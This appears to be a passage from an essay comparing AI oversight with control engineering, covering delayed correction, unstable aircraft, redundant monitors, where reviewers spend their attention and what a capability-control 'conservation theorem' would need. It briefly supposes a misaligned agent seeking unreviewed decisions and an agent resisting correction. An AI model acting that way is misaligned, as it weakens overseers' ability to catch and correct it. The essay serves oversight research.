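AI overseers often have advance information because they can test a model before release or read an agent's plan before it acts. Millidge adds that developers could pause a self-improving system after each round and take as long as they needed to check it. A pilot can't pause an aircraft in flight to do the same. The benefit depends on how much the advance information reveals, as with the preview channel in Martins and colleagues' theorem. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), for example, models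 a supervisor who sees the AI's recommendation but cannot separately observe the error in it.

Of the conditions in control engineering, limited bandwidth carries over best. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three ways to oversee a system. People who approve every decision have the most control, but they work slowly and start rubber-stamping when the volume rises. People who watch for exceptions have to stay vigilant, and their vigilance fades over time. People who only set objectives and review overall results notice harm to individuals late. Each position also has blind spots. For example, a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level command, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026).

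Human bandwidth can also shrink as people oversee automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this work erodes the skills and familiarity they need in rare emergencies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that more oversight can undermine the autonomy that makes agents worth deploying, so adding it is not a complete remedy.

The loss from slow feedback can shrink over time. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) analyses a controller that adjusts its caution to keep average loss near a target. If feedback arrives at most D steps late, the delay adds a term proportional to D/(t + 1) to the guarantee after t steps. For a delay of 50 steps, that fraction is about 0.5 after 100 steps and 0.005 after 10,000. Because the guarantee covers only average loss, it gives little protection against a single irreversible mistake.

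### The agile but unstable aircraft

Bode's theorem also requires the loop to be stable once the controller is connected. Nobody has a general test of this for AI oversight, and even if the condition held, the theorem would not relate capability to control. The better parallel is the decision to build an unstable aircraft such as the X-29. Its designers accepted a harder control problem in return for performance, and they did so before anyone had designed a controller. Stein notes that instability can make an aircraft more manoeuvrable and quicker to respond, as well as saving weight and lift.

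General-purpose AI may involve a similar choice. Adaptive Agents' *Beyond Alignment* compares it to stem cells, which can turn into many kinds of tissue but are harder to constrain in advance than a single-purpose tool. Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, argues that language models are versatile because they can learn a task from instructions in the prompt, and that attackers use the same ability to elicit unsafe behaviour. The paper concludes that solving alignment would be difficult without severely reducing what the models can do. This tradeoff is plausible for models of that design, but the argument does not prove that it holds for every possible design.

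Engineers can sometimes get the performance without the instability. Stein's example is the Airbus A320, an airliner that has a stable airframe and uses computers to carry the pilot's commands to the main control surfaces. The A320 went on to build a strong safety record.

When a system is unstable, the speed of correction becomes critical. Stein stresses that no controller of limited strength can bring an unstable system back from every starting point. Suppose a deviation x grows at a rate px and an overseer can reduce it by at most u per day. Once x exceeds u/p, it keeps growing even under full correction. If the correction starts τ days late, the overseer can recover only from deviations that begin below

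(u/p)e^(−pτ).

The table takes u as 1 unit per day.

| Growth rate p (per day) | Time to double without correction (days) | Recoverable if correction is immediate | Recoverable if correction starts after 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 | below 10 | below 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | below 5 | below 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | below 2 | below 0.06 |

A weekly review might be adequate for the first system and almost useless for the third. An agent that resisted correction would make matters worse by reducing u. No one has measured p for a deployed AI system, and the evidence does not show that p rises steadily with capability.

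An unstable aircraft also cannot fly without its controller. Stein put the failure rate of very good electronics at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per hour, so designers install several control channels and use the output that most of them agree on. With three independent channels that each fail once in 1,000 hours, the chance of losing two or more in any given hour is about 3 in a million. This calculation does not hold if all three contain the same design error, so the A320's designers used two brands of processor and had different teams write the software. Developers who rely on several AI monitors face the same problem if the monitors come from one model and miss the same things.

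### Moving fragility to where it does least damage

Designers would still have useful work to do if the total were conserved. Khammash's example is the early telephone amplifier. Feedback made it almost immune to drift in its vacuum tubes but sensitive to two resistors. In a modern version, a 1 per cent change in either resistor changes the output by about 0.91 per cent. This was a good trade because precise resistors are far easier to make than precise high-gain amplifiers.

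*Cell Lineages and the Logic of Proliferative Control* (Lander, Gokoffski and colleagues, 2009) found the same principle in the tissue that mice use to smell. The paper modelled how this tissue keeps a steady number of nerve cells and replaces them after injury. In the model, the tissue could not do both well with a single feedback loop acting on intermediate cells. If doubling the stem cells was to change the final number of nerve cells by no more than 32 per cent, feedback could not even double the speed of regeneration. Adding a second loop, which acted on the stem cells, allowed both rapid regeneration and a final number that did not depend on the starting number of stem cells.

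The second loop had its own weakness, because it made the number of nerve cells depend directly on the strength of the feedback. Feedback 10 per cent stronger would leave about 9 per cent fewer cells. Lander and colleagues argue that the aim of control is to manage fragility, not eliminate it. A good design moves fragility to quantities that are more reliable or easier to regulate, or to outputs where errors do less harm.

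Not every feedback system has such a tradeoff. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in the Robustness of Biological Systems with Feedback Regulation*, modelled five simple genetic circuits and found that robustness to one parameter conflicted with robustness to another in only two of them.

Overseers of AI can apply the same principle to their attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, each with a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 100 and catches every error among those. A mistake would do 100 units of harm in 50 of the decisions and 1 unit in the other 950. Without review, the expected harm is 119 units. Checking 100 decisions at random lowers it to about 107, while checking all 50 serious decisions and 50 others lowers it to 18.

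This approach has a limit that aircraft designers do not face, because attackers look for the decisions that nobody reviews, and a misaligned agent might too, while gusts of wind do not seek out the frequency at which an aircraft is weakest. Developers also have to know where a change has shifted the fragility, and the experiments on cross-risk effects showed that testing a defence only against its target can miss harm elsewhere. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a broader check, which compares a model's answers before and after a change and forms hypotheses about the differences. For one altered model, these included more false statements, more self-contradiction and weaker correction of its own mistakes.

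### What a conservation theorem for AI would need

A real conservation theorem would have to supply four things:

- a measurable quantity that stays the same when developers exchange capability for control;
- a common unit for the two, with a reason for choosing it;
- a defined class of systems that includes real ones;
- a bound that holds for every training method, including methods nobody has invented.

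The formal results in the earlier sections each supply part of this.

| Result | What it supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby's law; Touchette and Lloyd | A bound in bits for every regulator | A measure of capability, and a fixed total |
| Rice's theorem; Pérez-Acle | An exact class of programs | The amount of control lost |
| Gumbau Mezquita | A class of self-modifying systems | A quantity, since the invariant is a yes-or-no answer |
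| Panigrahy and Sharan | A proof for every accurate, trusted system | A measure of how much capability is lost |
| Yao | An exact count of policies | A link to trained models, which are not random draws |
| Li and Lu | A measure of behaviour in bits | Measurements of real oversight |
| Off-switch game | One unit of value for acting and deferring | A total that does not depend on beliefs and human error |
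| Thornley | A class of agents defined by their preferences | A bound on agents trained to have other preferences |
| Holtman; Nayebi | Guarantees of control for particular designs | Any limit on other designs |
| Tsipras and colleagues | A bound for every classifier, in percentages | Realistic data, and a measure of control |
| Schmidt and colleagues; Prach and Lampert | Bounds for every learning algorithm | A limit that more data cannot remove |
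| Yang and colleagues | A proof that separated data allow accuracy and robustness together | Any conserved loss |
| Sun and colleagues; Morris and colleagues | Upper limits on lost performance | A minimum loss |
| Trammell | A fixed chance of survival in one special case | A limit that developers could not avoid by choice |

A future conservation theorem would also have to account for positive results. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) presents a method that, without retraining, makes a model's responses safe with probability approaching one, under the paper's definition of safety. The method still trades safety against reward, but a conservation theorem would have to specify the minimum amount of reward that any such method must give up.

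*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) comes closer to meeting the four requirements. Young represents safety and capability as directions in a model's internal representation and defines the tax rate as cos²θ, where θ is the angle between them. The rate is 0.25 at 60 degrees and 0.03 at 80. Assuming linearity, Young proves that this angle determines the whole frontier between safety and capability. The same equation describes conflicts between two safety goals when capability is held constant. But training can change the representation, and so change the angle. The frontier would be permanent only if no training method could improve the angle beyond some limit.

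*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) proves a limit on the performance of every controller that must stay safe while it learns. In one example, a controller runs a device that may be healthy or worn. Larger commands earn more reward and reveal more about the device's condition, but they use up a worn device's safety margin. The controller therefore needs evidence that the device is healthy before it can safely issue commands large enough to provide that evidence.

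Suppose the task lasts 10,000 rounds and a healthy device can earn 1 unit in each. The safety margin, rate of wear and sensor noise are all 1, and the probability of a violation must be at most 1 in 100 million. A controller that treats the device as worn earns at most 100 units. The theorem then implies that any safe controller, however well designed, gives up on average at least 3,000 of the 10,000 units for safety when the device is in fact healthy.

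However, the loss depends on how noisy the sensor is. Halving the noise lowers the guaranteed loss to about 670 units, and halving it again lowers it to less than 2. Saligrama also proves that the average loss per round can shrink towards zero when the controller can repeat a safe and informative experiment, such as braking hard to learn how well a vehicle's brakes work. A developer faces a similar problem when the only way to learn whether an agent will behave well with wider access is to grant that access. A test environment that reproduced the real dangers without the real consequences would serve the same purpose as the braking test.
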